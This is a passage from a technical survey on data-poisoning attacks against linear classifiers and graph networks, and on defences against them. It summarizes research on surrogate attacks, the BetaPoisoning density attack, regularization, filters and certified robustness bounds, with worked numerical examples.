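If $V$ is large, the surrogate's local maxima depend heavily on which examples the attacker collected, and the victim's model may not have the same ones. Demontis and colleagues compare $S$ and $V$ only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

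The bound holds for small steps, but a poison point usually moves much farther, and over a whole attack the surrogate can even raise the victim's loss more than full knowledge does. Suppose the victim is the earlier one-parameter least-squares classifier, and the surrogate has the same data but a penalty ten times as strong. At $x_c=-1$ the victim's gradient is $-0.031$ and the surrogate's is $+0.032$, so $R=-1$ and the first small step on the surrogate lowers the victim's loss. But the fully informed attack moves the point left, toward a loss of 0.5, while the surrogate attack moves it right and stops at $x_c=6$, where the victim's loss is 0.608, close to the maximum of 0.613.

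### Transfer between classifiers of digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST, with 500 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images in each of ten random splits. Their eight surrogates were a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, logistic regression and a ridge classifier, each with weak and strong regularization. The victims also included random forests, which have no gradient, and neural networks. The table shows the victim's test error in percent after the attacker added 125 poison points, 20% of the combined training set. For the SVMs and logistic regression, a smaller $C$ means stronger regularization.

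| Surrogate | Linear SVM, $C=100$ | Linear SVM, $C=0.01$ | Logistic, $C=10$ | RBF SVM, $C=100$ | Random forest | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, $C=100$ | 29 | 6 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Linear SVM, $C=0.01$ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Logistic, $C=10$ | 33 | 7 | 32 | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| Logistic, $C=0.01$ | 40 | 26 | 37 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| RBF SVM, $C=100$ | 37 | 5 | 29 | 42 | 5 | 7 |
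| Full knowledge | 34 | 9 | 31 | 37 | – | – |
| No poison | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Lacking only the training data made little difference to the attack. When the surrogate was the same kind of learner as the victim and had the same settings, the error was within five percentage points of that from the full-knowledge attack in all eight pairs. Choosing the wrong learner or the wrong amount of regularization mattered much more. For example, poison made for the strongly regularized linear SVM raised the weakly regularized one's error to only 10%.

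The second column shows that an attack with full knowledge can fall far short of the worst case. The gradient attack raised the strongly regularized SVM's error to 9% when aimed directly at it, but poison made for a strongly regularized logistic regression raised the same SVM's error to 26%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead to better local maxima, as in the one-parameter example.

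They advise attackers to match the victim's level of regularization. Their results support this when poison makes up 5% of the combined set. For every victim they could also attack directly, the best surrogate had the same level of regularization as the victim, with one tie. At 20%, however, the best surrogate for all six linear victims, including the weakly regularized ones, was strongly regularized logistic regression or ridge regression.

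Gradient alignment is only a rough guide to choosing a surrogate. On the digits, its correlation with the ratio of the error caused by the surrogate attack to the error caused by the full-knowledge attack was 0.31, so it explained about a tenth of the variation. For evasion attacks on an Android malware detector, the correlation was 0.69. The variability of the surrogate's loss mattered less for poisoning than for evasion, and attacks built on the more variable SVM surrogates transferred better on average.

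Poison barely affected the random forests on the digits, possibly because they can fit a few outlying points without changing their predictions elsewhere. They did worse in a second experiment with photographs of faces, where the task was to tell one person from five others and each training set had 300 images. With 20% poison, their error rose from 21–22% to 24–31%, depending on the surrogate. Poison computed on one surrogate, strongly regularized logistic regression, raised every victim's error from 13–26% on clean data to 30–46%.

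### Knowing the distribution but not the sample

These experiments suggest that hiding the training data gives little protection, but Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that it can help a great deal. They compare two attackers who want to change which features the LASSO selects. The data-oblivious attacker knows the learner and the exact distribution of the data but must choose the poison before seeing the sample, while the data-aware attacker sees the sample first.

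Deng and colleagues' LASSO minimizes the sum of squared errors plus $2\lambda\|w\|_1$. Let $c_j$ be the sum, over the training examples, of feature $j$ times the prediction error $y_i-f(x_i)$. A feature keeps zero weight as long as $|c_j|\le\lambda$. Suppose the attacker adds $k$ examples in which feature $j$ equals 1, all the other features equal 0, and the response is 1. They increase $c_j$ by $k$ and don't affect the other features, so feature $j$ enters the model once

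$$c_j+k>\lambda .$$

With $\lambda=100$, a feature with $c_j=0$ requires 101 poison points. If another irrelevant feature has $c_j=80$ in this sample, it requires only 21. The data-aware attacker can look for such a feature, whereas the oblivious attacker has to guess. Spreading the poison over many features doesn't help, because the poison points are limited in size.

The theorem shows that this gap can be arbitrarily wide. For any number of poison points, there is a regression problem with Gaussian data in which every oblivious attacker has at most a 1% chance of changing the selected features, while a data-aware attacker has at least a 99% chance. The same holds for any other two probabilities. In these problems, the LASSO still selects the correct features on clean data with high probability.

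The proof depends on a very large number of irrelevant features, because the strongest of many chance correlations is then far from typical. On average, the largest of 500,000 independent normal variables is about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 114 is only about 2.5 above it. This may help explain why surrogate data was enough for the PDF files with their 114 keywords, although Xiao and colleagues' attacker also had a less specific goal.

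Deng and colleagues also ran attacks in which the attacker saw only a random part of the training set and chose the most promising feature in it. In gene data with 19,993 features from 187 smokers, even half of the training set wasn't enough to identify the most vulnerable feature. On MNIST, which is less noisy, the number of poison points needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

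They sketch a similar result for classification. The data are points in the plane, a line through the origin separates the classes, and the learner picks the line with the fewest training errors. If the number of poison points is a share $\epsilon$ of the clean set, a data-aware attacker can cause an error of order $\epsilon$ by placing the poison on the learned line with labels that favour a rotated line. An oblivious attacker can add an error of only order $\epsilon^2$ on average. But this attacker doesn't know the direction of the true line, which a surrogate attacker could learn from even a small sample, so the result is weak evidence about surrogate attacks. The learner also isn't convex.

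A defender may also be able to remove most of the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that if a learner collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it, an attacker who sees the whole sample is nearly equivalent to one who can only corrupt the distribution in advance. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' theorem, which keeps the learner and the sample size fixed.

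The larger sample is polynomial in the size of the original but can still be enormous. For a learner that trains on $n$ examples, Blanc and Valiant's guarantee requires a sample of order $n^4(\ln D)^2$ for a fixed accuracy, where $D$ is the number of ways to corrupt one example. With 300 examples and 500,000 features that take two values each, this is about $10^{21}$ examples, ignoring constants. Blanc and Valiant also prove that some tasks require polynomially more data against the attacker who sees the sample.

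### Poison without retraining

The other objection concerns computation. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, ask whether an attacker on a linear classifier needs the bilevel problem at all. Their attack, called BetaPoisoning, places poison with one class's label where examples of the other class are densest. The attacker estimates the density from $m$ validation examples $x_k'$ of that other class and maximizes

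$$p(x_c)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m e^{-\|x_c-x_k'\|^2/h},$$

where $h$ is the average distance between two of these examples. Training doesn't appear in this formula, so the attacker never has to train a model or see the victim's training set.

To reduce the work further, the attacker writes the poison point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen validation examples and optimizes only the weights. For digits, 15 examples were enough, so the attacker optimizes 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values. CIFAR-10 photographs took 30 weights instead of 3,072 pixel values.

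Cinà and colleagues compared this attack with the gradient attacks in SecML and with random label flips, on linear SVMs and logistic regression with $C=1$ and $C=100$. They used two pairs of digits (4 and 0, 9 and 8) with 400 training and 1,000 validation images, and two pairs of photographs (frogs and ships, horses and ships) with 300 training and 500 validation images. Each test set had 1,000 images, and they ran each experiment five times.

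The density attack lowered accuracy on the digits about as much as the gradient attack, and sometimes more when regularization was weak. The results on photographs were consistent with this. The density attack was also effective compared with label flips on two problems with three digits, for which the SVM gradient attack wasn't designed. The table gives the average time in seconds to generate 100 poison points for digits and 75 for photographs, which made up 20% of the combined training set in each case. The ranges cover the two pairs of classes.

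| Victim and data | Gradient attack, $C=1$ | Gradient attack, $C=100$ | Density attack, either $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 123–132 | 149–168 | 11 |
| Logistic, digits | 261–285 | 458–460 | 11 |
| SVM, photographs | 79–116 | 40–47 | 6–7 |
| Logistic, photographs | 16,851–17,789 | 6,386–7,030 | 7–9 |

The density attack was 6 to 17 times as fast against SVMs and up to about 2,600 times as fast against logistic regression. A random label flip takes practically no time, since the attacker only has to pick an example.

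Logistic regression's extreme running times probably come from inverting its Hessian, which takes about 60 times as long with 3,072 features as with 784. The total time grew by about that factor at $C=1$, but only by a factor of about 15 at $C=100$. The SVM's times didn't rise because the size of its linear system depends on the number of margin points, not the number of pixels. Conjugate gradients would avoid inverting the Hessian, so some of the gap may be due more to the implementation than to the gradient method.

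### Why the shortcut works on linear models

A flexible classifier can give a small cluster of poison points its own region without changing its other predictions. A linear classifier has only one boundary, so adjusting to poison in the middle of a class has to move, tilt or flatten its score function for all the other points too.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's merging argument implies that a batch of random label flips from one class has the same effect on an SVM or logistic regression as copies of a single point in the interior of that class. This helps explain why placing poison at one location can be enough, but it doesn't show that the densest point is the best location.

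How well poison works at the densest point depends on the box. In the one-parameter least-squares example, the density attack places its negative poison on the only positive example, at 1. This is the best position within the range of the clean data and gives a validation loss of 0.281, but a gradient attack without the box can raise the loss to 0.613. In Cinà and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration, the bilevel optimum is also far from the densest region.

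The concentration also makes the poison easier to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found that the poison points lie close together near the mean of the other class. Two simple distance tests identified all of them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without false alarms. They designed the tests for this attack, so the result doesn't mean that gradient-based poison is harder to find in general.

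### What a fair comparison would require

Equal damage from the two attacks could mean that the density attack is good or that the gradient attack got stuck. The second is plausible because Demontis and colleagues' direct attack on a strongly regularized SVM was much weaker than a surrogate attack. More starting points might improve the gradient attack but would make its run times even longer. The density attack did best relative to the gradient attack at $C=100$, but with only two settings of $C$, we can't tell a change in the victim's vulnerability from a change in how often the gradient search fails.

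The gradient attack also had an advantage in this comparison, because it was given the victim's training set and the density attack was not. Which attack is more suitable may also depend on how many points the attacker can submit. An attacker limited to one or two points has more reason to spend minutes optimizing them than one who can submit a hundred.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) provides a baseline for random label flips on all ten MNIST digits, with 8,000 training images. Changing 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.1% to 83.0%, of a linear SVM from 84.0% to 79.1%, and of a random forest from 94.8% to 94.0%. The study didn't test a gradient attack, so its results can't be used to compare random flips with one. It also used a single random seed, and on pictures of clothing the SVM lost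 more accuracy with 10% of the labels changed than with 20%.

*SoK* (2025) covers more than 32 attack and defence strategies under common conditions, but its setting is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) criticises the use of different data sets and metrics across studies, and proposes the amount of computation as one of the standard measures.

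*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that some test examples are much easier to get misclassified than others, so an attack's average success over random targets is a poor guide to its success on the hard ones. Indiscriminate attacks like those on the digits don't have individual targets, but their results also vary from one training sample to the next, and five or ten random splits give only a rough estimate of that variation.

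## Regularization, filtering and provable limits on damage

A defender can also use the implicit gradient, as a measure of how strongly the model responds to a single training point. The response contains the inverse Hessian, and a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so a stronger penalty tends to make the response smaller. In the one-parameter least-squares example with the poison point at $x_c=1$,

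$$\frac{d\hat w}{dx_c}=-\frac{5+\lambda}{(3+\lambda)^2},$$

which is $-0.375$ at $\lambda=1$ and $-0.089$ at $\lambda=10$.

A similar limit holds for whole poison points. Suppose the learner uses the hinge or logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds 1, and has no unpenalized bias. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, then $q$ poison points can unbalance the stationarity condition at the clean model by at most $qR$, and strong convexity gives

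$$\|\hat w_{\text{poisoned}}-\hat w_{\text{clean}}\|\le\frac{qR}{\lambda}.$$

The same argument shows that the clean model's norm is at most $nR/\lambda$. A stronger penalty therefore lowers both limits in the same proportion, which need not protect the classifier's predictions, because they depend only on the sign of the score. In the least-squares example, $\hat w=(2-x_c)/(2+\lambda+x_c^2)$ is negative whenever $x_c>2$, so no penalty strength prevents a poison point beyond 2 from reversing the classifier.

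### Does more regularization help the defender?

Demontis and colleagues argue that regularization limits the damage from poisoning, because strongly regularized models have smaller gradients. For an SVM, the gradient is proportional to the poison point's dual weight, which can't exceed $C$. Cinà and colleagues likewise found SVMs and logistic regression less robust at $C=100$ than at $C=1$, where regularization is stronger. Neither group filtered the training data, and both trained on only a few hundred images.

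Part of the advantage of strong regularization comes from weak attacks. Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularized linear SVM was damaged much more by poison computed on a logistic regression than by the direct attack. Strong regularization still helped against that poison, but much less than it did against direct attacks.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found the opposite on the Enron emails. They computed poison for one penalty weight and trained on it with penalty weights from a tenth to ten times that value. When the defender filtered out emails far from their class mean, the error generally rose with the penalty. They explain that a strongly regularized model can't fit the clean data and the poison at once, so fitting the poison even slightly lowers its accuracy on the clean data.

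A least-squares classifier with two features and no bias can show this effect. The clean points are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, and the attacker adds $(3,1)$ with label $-1$.

| $\lambda$ | Clean model | Poisoned model | Distance moved | Score of poison point | Clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | $(0.95,\,0)$ | $(0.59,\,-2.52)$ | $2.55$ | $-0.75$ | both right |
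| $1$ | $(0.67,\,0)$ | $(0.07,\,-0.60)$ | $0.85$ | $-0.40$ | both right |
| $10$ | $(0.17,\,0)$ | $(-0.04,\,-0.08)$ | $0.22$ | $-0.19$ | both wrong |

With a weak penalty, the learner fits the poison point by giving a large weight to the second feature, which the clean points don't use. A strong penalty keeps that weight small, so the learner relies more on the first feature, where the poison point outweighs the clean ones. The classifier reverses once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. In the table, the strongest penalty allows the smallest movement but also the most errors.

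The two sides also studied different amounts of regularization. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang weight their penalty against the average loss, so their range corresponds to $C$ from about 0.0003 to 0.03. Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularized SVM, at $C=0.01$, falls in the part of that range where the penalty is weaker, and all of Cinà and colleagues' models lie far outside the range. This comparison is rough because word features and pixels have different scales. The two sides' results are compatible if a moderate penalty protects a learner that would otherwise overfit, while a very strong one stops it from fitting the poison and the clean data separately.

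### Tuning the penalty on poisoned data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, object that earlier studies kept the penalty fixed as the amount of poison grew. Xiao and colleagues, for example, tuned it on clean data. A real learner might tune it again after collecting new data, so they let the learner choose $\lambda$ to minimize the loss on a small trusted validation set, while the attacker chooses the poison to maximize the same loss:

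$$\min_\lambda\ \max_{x_c}\ L\big(\hat w(x_c,\lambda)\big).$$

They solve this by taking gradient steps for both the attacker and the learner. As written, the attacker moves last, after $\lambda$ is fixed. A learner who tunes $\lambda$ after the poisoning would move last instead, which can only lower the loss. The two orders give the same loss at an exact saddle point, but this problem is not convex and may not have one.

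On three image data sets, poisoning greatly increased the error of logistic regression when the penalty was tuned on clean data. With a very large fixed penalty, the error barely rose, but it was already high without poison. Re-tuning the penalty worked well both with and without poison, and the selected penalty increased with the share of poison.

Re-tuning doesn't always strengthen the penalty. In the two-feature example, a learner with trusted copies of the clean points would choose $\lambda=0$, which fits them perfectly. In the one-parameter example with the poison point at its most damaging position, 4.65, every finite penalty gives a negative parameter, so the learner would make the penalty as large as possible. This lowers the validation loss from 0.613 to 0.5.

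In a larger study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) replaced up to 35% of 5,000 training images with poison. Re-tuning helped with both the squared and LASSO penalties, and they also recommend it for small neural networks. For logistic regression on digits, the penalty stopped growing once there was enough poison. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't offer the same protection, because every validation fold contains poison too. A larger trusted set didn't always help the learner, because the attacker in these experiments knows the set and can use it to find poison that works on new data.

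These results depend on the trusted set, which had 500 or 1,000 examples. That is a large amount of trusted data, since Biggio and colleagues' digit classifiers had only 2–5% error after training on about 100 images. The experiments also used no filter, which is one reason Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say their findings are not directly comparable with those on the Enron emails.

### Filters and an upper bound on damage

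A filter removes suspicious points from the data before training. A filter with fixed limits acts as a tighter box constraint on an attacker who must get past it. In the one-parameter example, suppose the filter accepts negative examples only within a distance of 2 from the clean one at $-1$. The poison point must then lie between $-3$ and $1$, and the highest validation loss the attacker can cause falls from 0.613 to 0.281.

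Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combine two filters. If $\mu_y$ is the mean of class $y$, the filters accept a point only if

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|(x-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big|\le s_y .$$

The first condition defines a sphere around the class mean. The second defines a slab, which limits how far the point may lie from its class mean along the line between the two means. In the simplest version, the filter is an oracle that uses the true means, so the poison can't influence it.

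The aim is to bound the damage from every attack that passes the filter. Let $\bar L(w)$ be the average loss on the $n$ clean training points, let $\epsilon$ be the number of poison points as a share of $n$, and let $\mathcal A$ be the set of examples the filter accepts. The bound takes four steps:

1. Replace the test loss of the poisoned model $\hat w$ with its clean training loss, $\bar L(\hat w)$. This is an approximation, which is reasonable if there is enough data and the model isn't too flexible.
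2. Add the loss on the poison points. Losses are never negative, so the total is at least as large as $\bar L(\hat w)$.
3. Assume that the learner trains on all the clean data, although the filter removes some of it. This is the second approximation, and it is poor if the filter removes important points.
4. Compare with any fixed model $w$. The learner minimizes the total training loss, so its total can't exceed that of $w$, and each poison point costs $w$ at most as much as the worst example the filter accepts.

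The worst-case test loss is therefore, approximately, at most

$$U(w)=\bar L(w)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal A}\ell(w;x,y).$$

Every $w$ gives such a bound, and the defender looks for the lowest. This avoids the difficulty of the bilevel problem, because in step 2 the attacker maximizes the same quantity that the learner minimizes. $U$ is convex in $w$ for any set $\mathcal A$, even a discrete one. To minimize it, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the accepted example with the highest loss under the current model and adjust the model to reduce $U$. These examples form a candidate attack, whose total training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case total. With enough poison points, the upper and lower bounds meet.

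For a small example, let half of the clean points lie at $1$ with label $+1$ and half at $-1$ with label $-1$. The learner minimizes the hinge loss of a one-parameter classifier without a penalty, and the filter accepts any point from $-1$ to $1$ with either label. For $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$U(w)=(1-w)+\epsilon(1+w),$$

which is lowest at $w=1$, where it equals $2\epsilon$. With 10% poison, the average hinge loss is at most 0.2. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 20%. In fact, no such attack can make the learner choose $w$ below 1, so the clean loss stays at zero. The bound is loose because of step 2, since all of the remaining loss falls on the poison. It is tighter when the model ends up fitting the poison well.

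Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the bound for SVMs on the digits 1 and 7 and on Dogfish, Koh and Liang's dog and fish images. The oracle filter guaranteed an error of at most 7% and 10% respectively with poison equal to 30% of the clean set, subject to the two approximations. The strongest attack they tried caused at most 4% error on either data set. The gradient attack did worse than the candidate attack and seemed to get stuck at local optima. (Mei and Zhu also told them that the convexity claim in the 2015 machine-teaching paper was incorrect.)

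Text was much easier to poison. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 word features, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle filter. The class means are close together, and the many irrelevant words let the attacker alter the poisoned points while still passing the filter. The upper bound was well above the loss the attack achieved, partly because the bound allowed fractional word features.

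A real filter has to estimate the class means from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, such a filter still kept the certified loss low on both image data sets. With 30%, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later found that attacks optimized against known filters can succeed with as little as 3% poison.

Calculating the bound also requires clean data, so researchers can use it to test a defence in advance, but it is not a guarantee for a deployed system. It assumes a convex loss, because step 4 fails if training can end at a poor local minimum.

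### Which data resist poisoning

The contrast between digits and text led Suya, Zhang and colleagues to ask whether some data are inherently hard to poison (*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, 2023). They first solve exactly a case with one feature, where the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\gamma_1<\gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner minimizes the hinge loss over the bias $b$ and the weight $w\in\{-1,1\}$. The attacker can place poison anywhere from $-u$ to $u$.

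An optimal attack uses only the two ends of this range, and it either shifts the decision boundary or reverses the classifier. The shift is found by setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to $b$ to zero. Each poison point at an end adds a constant slope of $+1$ or $-1$, so the boundary moves until the slope of the clean loss balances the total slope from the poison, which is at most $\epsilon$. For a reversal, the poison must offset the entire difference between the clean losses of the correct and the reversed classifier.

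With $\sigma=1$ and 3% poison, the result of the theorem for two pairs of classes is:

| Class means | Clean error | Error after shifting the boundary | Range $u$ needed to reverse | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ and $2$ | $2.28\%$ | $2.36\%$ | $96$ | $97.7\%$ |
| $-0.5$ and $0.5$ | $30.9\%$ | $30.9\%$ | $27$ | $69.1\%$ |

Shifting the boundary has almost no effect in either case. Reversal is disastrous, but for well-separated classes it requires poison very far from the data. Fixing the size of $w$ is a simplification, and a learner that can also choose very small parameters may be easier to reverse.

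For linear classifiers with more features, Suya and colleagues prove an upper bound, which is essentially $U$ evaluated at the clean model. For the hinge loss, the error is at most

$$\bar L(\hat w_{\text{clean}})+\epsilon\,(1+\text{Size}),$$

where Size is the range of scores that the clean model assigns to permitted poison points. With 3% poison, the second term is 0.33 for a Size of 10. For a Size of 100 it is 3.03, which says nothing about an error rate.

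They then ran four strong attacks on several data sets, without a filter and with poison equal to 3% of the clean set. The table compares the largest increase in a linear SVM's error with two ratios: the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the classes, and the same distance divided by Size.

| Data set | Clean error | Increase, in points | Distance / deviation | Distance / Size |
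|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | $0.3\%$ | $2.7$ | $6.92$ | $0.24$ |
| Digits 1 and 7 | $1.2\%$ | $2.4$ | $6.25$ | $0.23$ |
| Adult | $21.5\%$ | $3.2$ | $9.65$ | $0.33$ |
| Digits 4 and 9 | $4.3\%$ | $6.6$ | $4.44$ | $0.14$ |
| Dogfish | $0.8\%$ | $7.9$ | $5.14$ | $0.05$ |
| Enron | $2.9\%$ | $31.9$ | $1.18$ | $0.01$ |

Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. Adult has the highest clean error but is hard to poison. Removing the emails near the boundary from Enron lowered its clean error to 0.2% but left it just as vulnerable. The two ratios predict the damage better, although this is only a correlation across seven data sets. For Adult, the ratios also depend on leaving out the test points that the clean model already misclassified.

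Filtering improves the second ratio because it reduces Size. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised this ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error after poisoning fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. Dogfish was far more robust even though its ratio was only 0.05. Enron's main weakness is therefore probably the overlap between its classes, which the filters didn't change.

### Using the KKT conditions for the defender

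*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses the learner's KKT conditions to certify predictions rather than to construct attacks. The attacker can flip a limited number of training labels but can't change features. An SVM's prediction for a test point $x_t$ is certified if no permitted set of flips changes it.

Let $\tilde y_i$ be the labels after flipping and let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean model. The SVM has no bias, so the problem is to minimize

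$$\operatorname{sign}\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x_t)\big)\sum_i\tilde y_i\alpha_iK_{ti}$$

over the labels and the dual weights, where the weights must solve the SVM's dual problem for those labels. The KKT conditions replace that inner problem:

$$\tilde y_i\sum_j\tilde y_j\alpha_jK_{ij}-1=u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0,$$

with $u_i,v_i\ge0$ and $0\le\alpha_i\le C$. The left side of the first equation is the earlier quantity $g_i$, so $u_i$ can be positive only for reserve points and $v_i$ only for error points.

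These conditions contain products of unknowns, but all of them can be made linear without approximation. The product $z_i=\tilde y_i\alpha_i$, for instance, satisfies two conditions, each of which amounts to a pair of linear inequalities:

$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad |z_i-C\tilde y_i|\le C-\alpha_i .$$

If $\tilde y_i=1$, these inequalities force $z_i=\alpha_i$, and if $\tilde y_i=-1$, they force $z_i=-\alpha_i$. The products $\tilde y_iz_j$ work the same way. For complementary slackness, two binary variables per training point decide whether $u_i$ and $v_i$ may be positive. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per training point. If its minimum is positive, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solution gives a set of label flips that changes the prediction.

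The certificate requires a global solution, and for global solutions the KKT replacement is equivalent to the original problem. Solvers can often find one here because labels take only two values, so products involving them can be rewritten in linear form. The continuous features in Costa and colleagues' problem leave products that can't be rewritten this way, and the gap between their global bounds never closed.

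A learner with one feature and $C=1$ illustrates the certificate. Suppose the training points lie at $1$, $1$ and $1.5$, all labeled $+1$, and the test point is at $1$. Flipping the label of either point at $1$ gives a test score of $\frac23$, and flipping the one at $1.5$ gives $\frac12$. The minimum is positive, so the prediction is certified against one flip. If the third point lies at $3$ instead, flipping its label gives a score of $-\frac13$, and the certificate fails.

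The method also covers very wide neural networks trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer. In the limit of infinite width, such a network makes the same predictions as an SVM that uses the neural tangent kernel. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied this to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, using information from neighbouring nodes.

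They issue two kinds of certificate. The first checks each test node separately, so the attacker can choose different flips for each one. The second, a collective certificate, finds the largest number of predictions that a single set of flips can change across the whole test set. The table gives the average share of predictions that remain unchanged under the worst such set. GCN is a standard graph network, and the plain network ignores the links.

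| Data set and model | 5% of labels flipped | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (two classes), GCN | $86.4\%$ | $55.6\%$ | $46.8\%$ |
| Cora-ML (two classes), plain network | $66.0\%$ | $44.0\%$ | $40.0\%$ |
| Citeseer (two classes), GCN | $65.6\%$ | $50.0\%$ | $41.6\%$ |
| Citeseer (two classes), plain network | $65.2\%$ | $43.2\%$ | $41.2\%$ |

When the attacker can flip 20% of the labels on Cora-ML, the separate certificates guarantee no predictions for any of the models, while the collective certificate guarantees more than 40% of predictions for every graph network shown. The collective guarantees level off at intermediate budgets, and Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why.

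These training sets are tiny. The two-class version of Cora-ML has 20 labels, so a 15% budget allows up to three flips. That gives 1,351 possible labelings, few enough to train an SVM on each. The program becomes more useful as the number of labels grows, but its running time can grow exponentially, and Cora-ML and Citeseer are about the largest graphs it can handle. For finite-width networks, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

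*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) had earlier used a similar program for attacks that change features. Its certificates are valid but not exact, so it can fail to certify a prediction that no permitted attack could change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) continue the work on exact certificates. The second also covers ensembles whose members train on separate parts of the data and vote.
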